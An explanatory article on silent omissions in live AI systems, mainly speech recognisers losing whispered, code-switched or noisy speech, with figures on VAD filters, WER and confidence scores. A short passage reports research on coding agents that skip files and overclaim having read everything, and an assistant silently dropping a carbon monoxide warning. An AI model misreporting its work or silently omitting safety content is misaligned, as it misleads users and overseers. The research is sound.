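# Silent omissions in live AI systems that get no second try

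## What a silent omission is and when there is no second try

A silent omission is content that should be in an AI system's output but is missing, with no sign in the output that it was left out. A speech recogniser can drop a sentence from a transcript, a tool that drafts medical notes can leave out a symptom, and a software agent can report on a folder of files without having opened all of them. The remaining text usually reads well, so the reader has no reason to look for more. Omissions are harder to repair in live use, where the person relying on the output often cannot ask again because the speech is over, nobody kept the recording, or someone has already acted on the result.

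### Silent omissions, disclosed omissions and commission errors

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a user with a generator and an attached garage who asks an AI assistant where to set up the generator out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered: "Under an eave or awning." This is a silent omission because the answer leaves out the warning about carbon monoxide and nothing in it hints that a warning belonged there.

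If the assistant had added, "I've left out the safety advice, ask if you want it," this would be a disclosed omission. The warning would still be missing, but the user would know to ask for it. If the assistant had instead said that the garage is fine as long as the door stays open, that would be a commission error, meaning content that the system wrongly added or altered. A commission error appears in the answer, so a careful reader can check it against a source. But as Cahyono points out, a fact-checker will pass an answer with the warning removed, because every sentence left in it can be true.

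How often an AI system omits content and how often it discloses the omission can change independently. In one of Cahyono's tests, the assistant's stored notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked it to keep things simple. Gemini left a critical item out of 68% of its answers, and 54% left something out without telling the user. Cahyono then added a one-line instruction not to drop such information and to admit when details were left out. Silent omissions fell to 5% of answers, but 58% still lacked a critical item, so the instruction mostly led Gemini to disclose omissions rather than avoid them.

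The definition covers only missing content that "should be in the output", so a short answer is not an omission in itself. With a different stored preference, the same model answered the generator question in 23 words and kept the warning about distance. Cahyono therefore marks some items for each question as critical, because they change the decision or protect the user, and others as safe to drop. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who judged AI answers about research papers similarly distinguished major omissions, some of which left an answer that looked plausible but was unusable in practice.

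Content can also be present but too thin to use. An answer can give a safeguard without the condition that triggers it, or a step without the check that should follow, and a simple count of omissions will treat both as present. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models' answers in Bengali and English and found no difference between the languages on its main omission measure. Yet its measures of coverage and success were clearly lower in Bengali for the two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A low omission count is therefore weak evidence that an answer was complete enough to act on.

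### The older meaning of an omission failure

The term "omission" comes from the study of distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by sending each other messages. *Reaching Agreement on Processor Group Membership in Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) defines an omission failure as a message that never arrives, and a performance failure as one that arrives after a set time limit. Designers study how long messages usually take, choose a limit that nearly all of them meet, and treat anything slower as lost. *Instructor's Guide for Distributed Systems* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994) says that a server has an omission failure when it does not respond to a request, and a response failure when it responds incorrectly.

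The usual remedy for an omission failure is a second try. When the time limit passes without a reply, the waiting computer sends the request again. Coulouris and colleagues note that repeating requests hides omission failures from the user, but can create new errors if the service is not idempotent, meaning that doing an operation twice has a different effect from doing it once. For example, repeating a payment request may pay the bill twice.

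Cristian and Fetzer (1999) observe in *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model* that many services promise no response time but still acquire a time limit, because whoever depends on them eventually decides that they have failed. At the highest level, this is the human user, who waits at a frozen screen for a while and then clicks again.

With AI, an omission can also be hidden in fluent output that looks complete. The reply arrives on time and in whole sentences, so no time limit expires and nobody clicks again. In the older vocabulary, the generator answer is not an omission failure, since the assistant did respond. It is closer to an unsignaled content failure, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.) defines as wrong or incomplete information delivered without a warning. That paper reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers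 nothing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of incidents in one agent system, uses "fail-plausible" for the related case in which a model turns an internal error into believable text. The older kind of omission still occurs in AI systems. For example, a voice assistant that hears a question and stays quiet has an omission failure in Cristian's sense, and the user will probably notice.

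### Three ways the second try is lost

A second try can happen only if someone knows it is needed and it is still possible. When an omission is silent, no one knows to try again. Three features of live use can also make a second try impossible.

One reason there may be no second try is that people use the output as the system produces it. Someone listening to a machine interpreter at a conference hears each sentence once, and the next one begins while they are still wondering whether something is missing. Live text also becomes final. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a study of live dictation, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) say that a system finalises text when it commits to it and stops revising it. A better transcript may appear the next day, but it doesn't help someone who had to follow the talk live.

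The source may also be gone. If a clinic deletes the audio of a consultation once the draft note exists, nobody can run the system again or check the note against the recording. The only remaining source is what the people in the room remember. If the clinic keeps the recording, a second try is still possible, even if nobody has an hour to listen to it again.

Finally, an action may already have followed the omission. The source may be intact and the system able to produce a complete answer, but that answer comes too late. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible actions of software agents. Work in a sealed-off test environment is reversible, and actions through another company's service can fall in between. Where actions are hard to undo, the same report recommends stronger automated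 monitoring that can halt an agent while it works. A person's action can also rule out a second try, for instance when they prescribe a drug based on a note that leaves out an allergy.

These conditions can hold separately or together, and each is a matter of degree. Someone who dictates an email can see the text on the screen and still remembers what they meant to say, so they have a second try until they press send. A deaf viewer of a televised debate depends on the captions in the moment, though the broadcaster may keep the footage for years. The claim that there is "no second try" therefore needs checking in each of the eight cases below, by asking which of the three conditions hold and how firmly.

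### Where content can disappear

Most live systems are chains of components, and any component can lose content. For example, a patient might say near the end of an appointment, "I stopped taking the blood thinner on Sunday," while an AI system drafts the doctor's note.

The loss can happen at capture, for example when the patient has turned away to pick up a coat and the microphone registers almost nothing. If the microphone does pick up the words, a filter in front of the main model may still discard them. Many speech systems use a voice activity detector (VAD), a small model that detects whether a stretch of audio contains speech, and some apps discard whatever it classes as silence. A quiet sentence can be discarded this way, and the main model then never receives it.

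The main model can lose the sentence as well. A speech recogniser may skip the words, or a language model may omit correctly transcribed words when it condenses twenty minutes of talk into half a page. The sentence can also be lost in delivery, if the note hits a length limit or a connection fails before the last part reaches the doctor's screen. Cristian lists similar mundane causes for ordinary networks, such as corrupted packets and a full buffer at the receiving end.

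The last stage is the final report, in which the system describes its own work. The sentence was lost at an earlier stage, but if the system tells the doctor that the note covers the whole visit, the doctor has a reason not to look for what is missing. These reports matter most with software agents, because a user who hands over a long task may read only the report.

The doctor sees the same note wherever the loss occurred. Even researchers with full transcripts often cannot tell at which stage a word was lost. Mansoor and colleagues sort dictation errors by the level at which they show up, but warn that these levels describe the output and do not prove a cause. With a commercial service, a missing word may have vanished in the provider's speech detection or in its recogniser, and an outsider cannot see which. They could isolate losses that occurred before the model only for the two systems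 they ran themselves. The stage matters because a more sensitive speech detector will not recover words that the recogniser skipped.

### How an error rate can hide a lost sentence

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the transcript with the correct text, called the reference, using the fewest possible edits. It then counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where a wrong word stands in place of the right one; deletions (D), where a spoken word has no counterpart in the transcript; and insertions (I), where the transcript has an extra word. With N words in the reference,

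WER = (S + D + I) / N

The sum counts every error equally. Mansoor and colleagues show how different two transcripts with the same score can be, using an example like a dictation of 11 sentences with 10 words each, where N is 110.

| What went wrong | S | D | I | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten wrong words, scattered | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/110 = 9.1% |
| Ten missing words, scattered | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10/110 = 9.1% |
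| One whole sentence missing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10/110 = 9.1% |

A reader will catch many of the scattered errors, because a wrong or missing word tends to break the sentence around it. The transcript with a lost sentence has 100 correct words in ten correct sentences, so no broken sentence alerts the reader. If the lost sentence was "Do not ship the order until I have called you," the transcript may be worse than having no transcript at all.

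Reporting deletions separately from substitutions only partly helps, because the last two rows of the table still look identical. The measure also has to account for where the missing words are. Mansoor and colleagues therefore count a missing stretch when five or more words in a row are absent. They count a cut-off ending, which leaves no visible gap in the text, when at least the last three words are absent.

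### Finding a record of what should be there

Nobody can count missing content from the output alone. In a distributed system, the protocol specifies which message is due, so a missing message is at least well defined. *The Fault Detection Problem* shows that general fault detection is possible for exactly two classes of fault, omission and commission. A summary or a spoken translation has no such protocol, so researchers need some other record of what the output should contain. They usually get it in one of three ways.

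The most common record is a reference text, such as a careful human transcript. Someone has to choose that text, and the choice affects what counts as an omission. Mansoor and colleagues wrote two references for each English dictation, one with the script the speaker was given and one with the words the speaker actually said. The two differed in 85 of 106 messages. If a speaker repeats a word that appears once in the script and the system removes the repeat, the removal is an omission only when judged against the spoken words. For open questions, where no single text is correct, the reference is a list of required points. Lists are weaker evidence because a judge must decide whether an answer covers each point. The two AI judges in Cahyono's study agreed on 82% of these decisions.

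Researchers can also plant an omission by removing a known item from a complete text, then test whether a checker notices. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) did this with 240 answer keys, which are lists of every acceptable answer to a question. Models reviewed each key in three versions: complete, with two wrong entries added, and with two valid entries deleted. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, caught 71% of the added entries and restored 10% of the deleted ones. The complete version is needed because a checker that always reports a gap would find every planted omission, and only its false alarms on complete texts would reveal the problem. The method's weakness is that planted gaps may not resemble the ones live systems leave.

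For software agents, the record can be a log of what the system read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and logged every action the agents took. They counted a file as touched if at least one line found nowhere else in the set entered the agent's context, the text the model has in front of it. They then compared the log with what the agent delivered. An agent that skipped files and said so made an admission, or disclosed omission. One that skipped files without saying so made a silent omission, and one that skipped files but claimed to have read everything made an overclaim, which adds a false statement to the missing work. The log shows whether an agent opened a file at all, but the threshold is lenient because a single line is enough, and that line may have had no effect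 on the review.

In ordinary live use, all three records are usually missing. No one has written a reference for a conversation still in progress, and if nobody keeps the audio, no one can write one later. Without the source, no one can try again or count the omissions. Rates of silent omission therefore come mainly from tests in which researchers kept a copy of the source, and the rate among real users may be higher or lower.

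## Live dictation that loses whispered words and whole passages

For dictation, researchers can make the missing record themselves by playing recorded speech into a live service as if someone were talking, then comparing the returned text with what the speaker said. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven speech recognisers this way between 1 October and 5 November 2026. They define dictation as speaking an email, a note or an instruction to an AI assistant and having the text go straight into another app. Only the speaker edits the transcript afterwards, so a missing word stays missing unless the speaker puts it back.

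### How the test worked

The team ran two of the eleven systems itself, the open models Whisper Large V3 and Qwen3-ASR. The other nine were commercial services from Google, OpenAI, Zoom, AssemblyAI, Deepgram, Meta and ElevenLabs. One member of the team read 106 scripted English messages aloud: 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The team added 20 clips from each of eleven other language and dialect sets, and built 400 recordings that each join two clips in different languages.

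A program streamed every recording in small chunks and in real time, as a microphone would. It then waited up to 30 seconds for the final text and scored only that text. Words that appeared in the provisional text but not in the final text counted as missing.

The study counts five or more missing words in a row as a missing stretch, and the loss of at least the last three words as a cut-off ending. A clip fails if its word error rate is 50% or more, the point at which the user would have to retype half the message, and counts as lost at 90% or more. For a two-language recording, the program aligns the transcript with the correct text of both parts and marks each word as heard, replaced or missing. A part counts as missing if fewer than 20% of its words are marked as heard.

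These rules for larger losses do not separate omissions from commission errors. A clip full of wrong words can count as lost, and a part can count as missing because the system translated it. Mansoor and colleagues therefore also report how many words had no counterpart at all and whether any text appeared where a missing part should have been.

Whispered speech is a realistic test because people do dictate this way. Business Report's *The next phase of AI at work?*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, describes a growing number of tech workers who whisper prompts to AI assistants instead of typing them. Ghoshal (2026), in *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, pictures a busy open-plan office that is nearly silent.

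Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that sells dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, so they have a stake in how other services look. But some of the worst results in the study come from their own deployments, and they released the English recordings and every transcript so others can check them.

### Similar scores on quiet speech, very different losses in a whisper

On quiet English, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe have nearly identical word error rates, 7.4% and 7.3%. On the whispered messages, Zoom's rate is 34.7% and GPT-Live's is 8.8%. Almost all of the gap comes from missing words. Zoom left out about 28% of the whispered words, and GPT-Live left out about 1%.

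This was not apparent in the quiet recordings, where every system left out between 1.1% and 2.7% of the words, and it was barely apparent in the other languages. Outside English, and excluding Urdu, where several systems used the wrong script, wrong words were the main problem for every system, and missing words came to between 1.9% and 5.7%.

Sixteen clips from one person are weak evidence for a difference between products. The 95% interval for the gap between Zoom and GPT-Live is 10 to 52 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Mansoor and colleagues therefore repeated the test on EARS, a public collection in which 107 people read the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. The table shows both sets of results for seven of the systems.

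| System | Quiet WER, one speaker | Whispered WER, one speaker | Whispered words missing, 107 speakers | Speakers with whispered WER of 20% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 6.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3% | 8.8% | 0.4% | 0 |
| OpenAI's realtime Whisper | 8.2% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Whisper, self-hosted | 8.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 20 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2% | 30.5% | 7.3% | 17 |
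| Zoom Scribe | 7.4% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 45 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 13.6% | 46.6% | 30.6% | 56 |

The same four systems (Zoom, Qwen and two AssemblyAI models) lost whispered words again, though AssemblyAI's losses were much smaller across the many voices in EARS than with the one reader. Self-hosted Whisper did worse on EARS, missing 10.4% of whispered words compared with 1.8% of the reader's, which is a good reason not to rank products on a single voice. Every EARS speaker reads the same well-known passage. The systems may have been trained on it, which may help them recognise it when the audio is faint, so losses on unfamiliar whispered text could be higher.

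The average loss is a poor guide to what happens in any one message. Zoom's loss of roughly one word in four was not spread evenly. Each of the four systems failed on 5 or 6 of the 16 whispered clips and lost 2 to 4 almost entirely, but transcribed many of the others well. Losses also vary by speaker. With Zoom, 45 of the 107 EARS speakers had a whispered error rate of 20% or more. Someone could whisper to Zoom for weeks and reasonably conclude that it handles whispering well.

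The position of the missing words also matters. Both AssemblyAI models cut the last three or more words off 4 of the 16 whispered clips. Zoom did this to none of them, although its overall error rate was similar. With so few clips, this difference could be luck. The shortened text can still be a complete sentence. If someone whispers "Send the draft to Maria, but not before Friday" and the last four words disappear, the remaining text is a clear instruction to send the draft now.

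Scoring transcripts against what the speaker actually said, instead of the script, changes each system's error rate on whispered speech by at most 1.5 points, so the choice of reference does not explain the lost whispered words.

### Finding the stage that lost the words

All four systems that dropped whispers on both tests detect on the server when speech or a speaker's turn has ended, so this detection seemed a likely cause. Most of the systems that kept the reader's whispers didn't need it, because Mansoor and colleagues had set them up to wait for the app to signal that the message was over.

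To test the suspicion, they changed the detection settings and replayed the 16 whispered clips. With Qwen, which ran on their own server, they made the speech detection more sensitive and had it wait for two seconds of silence before closing a segment. Missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. Qwen could transcribe most of the whispers, but the audio had not been reaching it. The new settings did not raise error rates on quiet speech, and Qwen still wrote nothing on recordings without speech.

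The same approach recovered few of the words the commercial services missed. When Zoom waited for 5 seconds of silence instead of 0.6, its missing words fell from 27.6% to 21.2%. With end-of-turn detection switched off, AssemblyAI's newer model still left out 22.7%, down from 25.7%. So the turn settings a customer can change account for only a small part of these losses. The rest happened inside the services, which Mansoor and colleagues could not inspect, so they classify them as recognition losses.

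A team that runs its own model can find and fix a bad default in an afternoon, provided it tests whispered speech. Customers of a hosted service can only complain or switch, and the service may improve or get worse without notice. The results describe these services as they were in October 2026.

### How a speech filter discards words before recognition

One of the Whisper deployments in the study had Silero, a popular open voice activity detector, in front of the recogniser. The filter works as follows:

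1. The app cuts the microphone signal into short windows, and Silero gives each window a probability that it contains speech.
2. While the probability stays below 0.5, the app sends nothing to the recogniser.
3. When a window scores above 0.5, the app starts sending. It includes the 96 milliseconds before that window, so that it does not clip the first sound of a word.
4. During a pause, the app sends at most 512 milliseconds of audio. After 544 milliseconds of what Silero classes as silence, it stops sending and returns to step 2.

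Suppose someone dictates three sentences and drops their voice for the second. If every window of the second sentence scores below 0.5, the app sends the recogniser only the first sentence, a short pause and the third sentence. Even a perfect recogniser would then return just those two sentences. It cannot flag the omission, because the pause it receives between them is of ordinary length.

Some detectors also apply a minimum length. According to its documentation, ricky0123's on-device detector treats a segment with too little detected speech as a false positive. *Speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for the speech-analysis program Praat, gives a standard minimum of a quarter of a second, and the program discards anything shorter. A quick "no" could fall under a limit like that. The same page suggests more padding around each segment if the detector clips the beginnings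 and ends of speech.

Whispers are a hard case for such a filter because the vocal cords do not vibrate, so the sound lacks the voicing of normal speech. Silero classed only 37% of the 32-millisecond windows in the whispered recordings as speech. TEN, a newer open detector, classed 79% of them as speech at the same threshold. (Neither figure should reach 100%, since the recordings also contain real pauses.)

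Mansoor and colleagues then ran self-hosted Whisper on the same audio with and without filtering. In the unfiltered version, Silero still chose where to cut the audio into segments, but the app sent every segment in full.

| Audio sent to self-hosted Whisper | Whispered WER, one speaker | Whispered WER, 107 speakers | Clips without speech that produced text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 10.1% | 11.5% | 6 of 10 |
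| Only what Silero classed as speech, plus short pauses | 51.4% | 38.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Only what TEN classed as speech, plus short pauses | 10.7% | 14.4% | 2 of 10 |

The model is the same in all three rows, so the jump from 10.1% to 51.4% comes from the filter. Most errors in the Silero row are omissions, with 44.6% of the reader's whispered words missing. On quiet speech, the Silero filter made almost no difference (8.0% with it, 8.3% without), so a developer who tested the app at a normal speaking volume would have had no reason to remove it.

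Lowering Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 did not fix the problem either. Silero still classed only 52% of the whispered windows as speech, and the error rate stayed at 41.1%.

Developers use filters because Whisper sometimes writes text when nobody is speaking, as the last column of the table shows. The self-hosted version produced a stray full stop or "so" on 6 of the 10 recordings without speech. Whisper-1, OpenAI's file-transcription service, wrote something on all 10, often "Thank you for watching." A filter prevents these commission errors by keeping silence from reaching Whisper, but it also causes silent omissions, which are much harder to spot than stray text.

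TEN looks like the better compromise on these recordings, though its advantage may not hold in every setting. *Window Size Matters* (2026) compared TEN and Silero on 7.1 hours of noisy speech. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random stretch of speech higher than a random stretch without speech, so guessing would get 0.5. TEN reached about 0.92 at every window length. Silero matched it near 32 milliseconds, the window it is built for, but fell to 0.63 at 20 milliseconds. When several people talking in the background were louder than the speaker, TEN was close to chance.

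That benchmark would not have predicted the whispering result. With windows of about 32 milliseconds, the two detectors looked equally good, but when run before Whisper, one removed nearly half of the reader's whispered words and the other hardly any. *Window Size Matters* did not measure how much speech the detectors cut off, and its conclusion leaves that as the next step.

An app can also have more than one filter, so a developer who finds and removes one could easily think the problem is solved when it isn't. In the Whisper deployment whose filter rules appear above, Silero never sent 2 of the 16 whispered messages and withheld 38 of the 428 whispered EARS clips. Switching it off lowered the error rate on the reader's whispered messages from 80.7% to 61.1%, which is still very high. The server behind it ran its own speech detection, which the team could not control or measure, and this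 may account for some of the remaining errors.

### Selecting English can remove the other language

Some people switch languages mid-message, for example to add a sentence in Spanish for a relative. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with 100 recordings that pair English with another language and 300 that pair two languages other than English. They ran the English pairs with both languages selected, with only English selected, and with automatic detection.

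With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and self-hosted Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. For these systems, the language setting behaves like a filter on which languages the user can speak. It is closer to a hint for GPT-Live, OpenAI's realtime Whisper and Meta, which lost the other language in at most 20% of recordings even with only English selected. A developer could guess this about GPT-Live from OpenAI's *realtime transcription* guide, which lists expected languages as context to add, along with product names and a description of the recording.

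If the user chose English, whether the lost sentence counts as an omission depends on what they meant by that choice. Someone who wants to keep a colleague's Spanish conversation out of an English note gets what they asked for, but someone who picked English during setup because they mostly speak it loses a sentence they later dictate in Hindi. Both see English text with no mark where the other sentence was.

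The transcript usually has nothing in place of the lost part. With English selected, Gemini lost a part in 93 of the 100 recordings and left it blank in 92 of them. Other failures are harder to classify because other text replaces the original words. Self-hosted Whisper translated the other language into English in 18% of the 50 recordings where that language has its own script. With both languages selected, Deepgram wrote the other part in Latin letters in 34% of those recordings, mostly as syllables that sounded like the Arabic or Mandarin original. A program that looks for gaps would miss both kinds of failure.

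Selecting more languages does not fully solve the problem. Zoom accepted only one language per session and lost a part in 62% of the English pairs under every setting. When Gemini detected the language automatically, it dropped the English part in 37 of the 100 recordings.

Much of the loss with ElevenLabs came from how it was set to finalise text, which appears to have nothing to do with language. By default it finalised the whole recording as one block, and it lost the non-English part even when that part was a Spanish recording it transcribed correctly on its own. When Mansoor and colleagues set it to finalise text at each pause of 300 milliseconds, the share of recordings with a lost language fell from 61% to 1%, measured on the 85 pairs of English and another language whose parts every system could mostly transcribe separately.

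That last figure makes the system look better than it is, because the team placed a pause of exactly 300 milliseconds between the two clips. The recordings are also artificial because the speaker and the room change where the clips join. A person who switches languages mid-sentence leaves no such pause, and the team does not report how often the system would transcribe the words in that case.

### Noise, and the service that returned nothing

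Background voices reversed some of the whispering results. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with VOiCES, a collection of audiobook sentences replayed in a room and recorded by a distant microphone. With babble in the room, GPT-Live left out 78% of the words and OpenAI's realtime Whisper 92%, although both had kept nearly every whispered word. Zoom, which had lost many whispered words, had the lowest error rate at 38.7%, with 24% of words missing. A service that handles whispering well may therefore be a bad choice in a crowded café.

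Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 babble clips, and the study scored those as empty transcripts. Its error rate on the other 33 was 40.3%, close to Zoom's, though those clips may have been easier. Mansoor and colleagues examined one of the silent sessions and found that it stayed open and returned "Add, and," 17 seconds after the audio ended. They did not trace the rest, so it is unclear whether the service had rejected the audio, had stalled, or was still working.

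An empty box is much less dangerous to the user than a partial transcript, because it is an omission failure in the old sense and the user knows to try again. GPT-Live's babble transcripts are worse because a hurried user who gets back a fifth of the words may take them for the whole message.

### What the person dictating could notice, and when

Dictation only weakly meets the "no second try" condition, because the speaker can repeat a lost sentence any time before pressing send, even if the app keeps no audio. Someone dictating an instruction to an AI assistant has less time to do this, because the assistant may start acting a few seconds after they stop talking.

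How soon a user could notice missing words depends on the service. Whisper, Qwen, Deepgram, Zoom and the AssemblyAI models usually finalised their first text 5 to 9 seconds into a message, so a user could in principle catch a missing opening while still speaking. Gemini, Meta and both OpenAI services, as the team configured them, finalised everything at the end. The typical wait after the audio ended was under 0.8 seconds for every service, so a message that looks complete appears almost at once.

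People rarely read continuously while they dictate. Liang, Al Madi and colleagues (2025), in *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, tracked the eyes of 20 university students who dictated social media posts of about 250 to 300 words. The students looked at the text for roughly half of the time they were speaking, but mostly jumped from word to word. They read continuously for only 7% to 11% of the time, whichever of five displays they used. When they reviewed the finished text, they read continuously for well over half of the time, but the researchers had told them to read from start to end and to rate the quality afterwards. Reviewing the text before sending it is the best chance to find a gap, but in ordinary use nobody requires users to do so.

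Careful reading may not catch an omission either, because the user has to remember what they said. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forgot their wording faster after speaking than after typing or handwriting, but remembered the gist. Someone who remembers only the gist will notice a missing topic but may well overlook a missing condition or exception.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, removed the memory problem by displaying the correct sentence on screen. Their 48 participants each dictated sentences of 5 to 10 words, heard the recognised version once in a synthetic voice, and then marked any errors on the displayed sentence. They located 62% of the missing words, 49% of the wrong words and 2% of the extra ones. With the correct text in front of them, participants found missing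 words more easily than other errors, but still failed to locate more than a third of them. People would probably find fewer in real use, because someone who dictates freely has no correct text to compare with. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a whole sentence missing from a long message of their own.

Software could use confidence scores to mark doubtful words, but only words in the transcript have scores. As *RED-ACE* (2022) points out, an omitted word leaves nothing to highlight.

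Newer dictation apps may make gaps harder to see because they tidy the text on purpose. Gemini and ElevenLabs both offer a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, one display replaced the speaker's words with a rewritten version about 80% as long, and participants found it easier to read and preferred it to the other displays. But users who expect the app to shorten and rephrase what they said can no longer treat a difference from their own words as a sign of error, so they may mistake a dropped sentence for deliberate editing.

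A user who notices the gap will naturally whisper the sentence again, which may fail for the same reason. When Mansoor and colleagues replayed 42 clips a week apart to three of the systems, two returned the same text and the third had almost the same error rate. A second whisper is a new recording, so it might get through, but if a filter is discarding whispers, speaking up or typing the sentence is more likely to work.

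## Long recordings and captions with missing stretches

Dictating a message usually takes a minute or two, but a recogniser that captions a debate has to run for an hour or more. It can stop writing while someone is still talking and then resume, leaving no visible gap in the transcript. Researchers call this long-form deletion. Arumugam, Chang and colleagues (2023) note in *Improved Long-Form Speech Recognition by Jointly Modeling the Primary and Non-Primary Speakers* that someone watching the captions live may think the product is stuck.

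### How a recogniser goes quiet during speech

The recogniser in that Google study is a transducer. It processes audio in short steps, and at each step it outputs either a piece of a word or a blank, which means there is nothing to add yet. Blanks are normal because speech has many more steps than word pieces. In a long-form deletion, the recogniser outputs only blanks through a stretch of speech. The software raises no error because a long run of blanks is also the correct output for silence.

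Arumugam and colleagues provoked the problem by adding bursts of noise to long, hand-transcribed recordings. They looked for missing words only after the noise stopped, because speech during the noise might be hard to hear. They kept the versions in which a recogniser dropped 25 words in a row, or about nine seconds of speech at 170 words a minute. This left 70 recordings totalling 20 hours.

Google used one model for voice commands, dictation and captions, with a label in the input identifying the task. The label made a large difference on the noisy recordings.

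| Model | WER | Deleted words | Runs of 25 missing words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled model, set to captions | 30.6% | 17.9% | 25 |
| Same model, set to dictation | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62 |
| Model without labels | 39.9% | 30.1% | 30 |
| Model without labels, with speaker markers | 37.5% | 27.0% | 28 |

Arumugam and colleagues blame conflicting training data. The correct transcript includes only the main speaker in the dictation examples but everyone in the caption examples, so the model learned to skip background voices in dictation and transcribe them in captions. They instead had the model transcribe everyone and insert a marker whenever the main speaker or the other speakers finish. Ordinary software can then remove the other voices if the user is dictating. This cut the long runs from 62 to 28 and left the error rate on ordinary dictation unchanged at 3.6%.

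The model and the recordings were the same in both settings, so the comparison is good evidence that the audio alone did not cause the silences. It is weaker evidence for the explanation about speakers. Google had only 23,000 hours of mostly clean dictation to train on, compared with 600,000 hours of noisier caption audio, so the model may have had too little training on noisy audio in its dictation setting. The counts also can't show how often users met the problem, because the team had selected recordings on which a recogniser had already failed.

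Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, could lose words for a different reason. It processes audio in 30-second windows and uses its own predicted timestamps to set where the next window begins. Early versions sometimes skipped the first or last few words of a segment. OpenAI reduced this by forcing the first timestamp to fall within the first second of the window, but described such rules as a workaround.

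Both accounts are now old, and long recordings also fail in other ways. Many systems cut the audio into short segments before recognition, which limits how far one failure can spread. But the speech detector that makes the cuts can discard quiet speech, as it did with whispered dictation. Some newer recognisers are built on language models and can get stuck repeating text. In *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026), such repetition was the main source of error on long recordings. Any reader can see this kind of commission error. It is less clear whether long silences have become rarer, since a total count of deletions does not reveal them.

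### Why a confidence score can rise when a sentence disappears

Many recognisers give each word they write a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the word is right. A deleted word has no score, so the gap is unmarked. Worse, apps often judge a whole transcript by its average score, which leaves out the deleted words.

Suppose someone says three ten-word sentences and mumbles one. The recogniser gives each word in the clear sentences a score of 0.95 and would give each mumbled word 0.65.

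| Transcript | Average confidence | Actual WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three sentences, every word correct | (20 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.65) / 30 = 0.85 | 0% |
| Mumbled sentence missing, the rest correct | (20 × 0.95) / 20 = 0.95 | 10/30 = 33% |

An app that asks the user to check any transcript scoring below 0.9 would flag the perfect one and pass the one missing a third of its words.

Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in real telephone speech. As they raised the minimum average confidence for keeping a transcript, every type of error became rarer at first. Above about 0.8, deletions started to rise again, so the transcripts with the highest scores may be among the worst for missing words.

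Omissions can also become more common when developers train a new model on the transcripts an earlier one was most confident about. Ragni and colleagues had a Swahili recogniser transcribe radio broadcasts and trained a new model on the quarter of the transcripts with the highest confidence. On a separate test of broadcast speech, the total error rate fell slightly, from 43.7% to 42.0%, but deletions rose from 19.0% to 25.5%.

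### Estimating how many words are missing

A program can still look for signs of a deletion in the words on either side of it. Ragni and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. They ran a recogniser on speech that had a correct transcript, lined up the two texts, and marked each place where the recogniser had left something out. The network then learned to predict those marks from clues such as the pause between two written words, how long each word lasted, and how unlikely the words were to follow each other.

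The network worked moderately well. It scored 0.73 to 0.74 at finding deletions after a word in three languages, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 at finding wrong words, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. It could not tell one missing word from a missing sentence, because it only predicted whether a gap existed. When the team used its predictions to choose better training transcripts, the new Swahili model's deletion rate was 23.7% instead of 25.5%.

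Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, predicted the number of missing words in each gap, including the gaps before the first word and after the last. They trained their model on the same kind of comparison, but with counts instead of yes-or-no marks. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the word error rate without a reference:

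estimated WER = (D + I + S) / (L + D − I)

L is the number of words in the transcript, and D, I and S are the predicted numbers of deleted, inserted and substituted words. The denominator estimates how many words the person said. In the example above, L is 20, and scores of 0.95 imply about one wrong word. If deletions are ignored, the estimated error rate is 1/20, or 5%. If the model predicts eight missing words between the two sentences, the estimate becomes (8 + 1) / (20 + 8), or 32%, close to the true 33%.

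The measured gains were much smaller. Deletion prediction reduced the typical error in the estimated accuracy from 0.226 to 0.216 on Google voice searches. Qiu and colleagues also lowered the recogniser's own error rate by 3% to 5%, but mainly through a separate score for the whole utterance. Searches are short, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would detect a sentence missing from an hour of speech.

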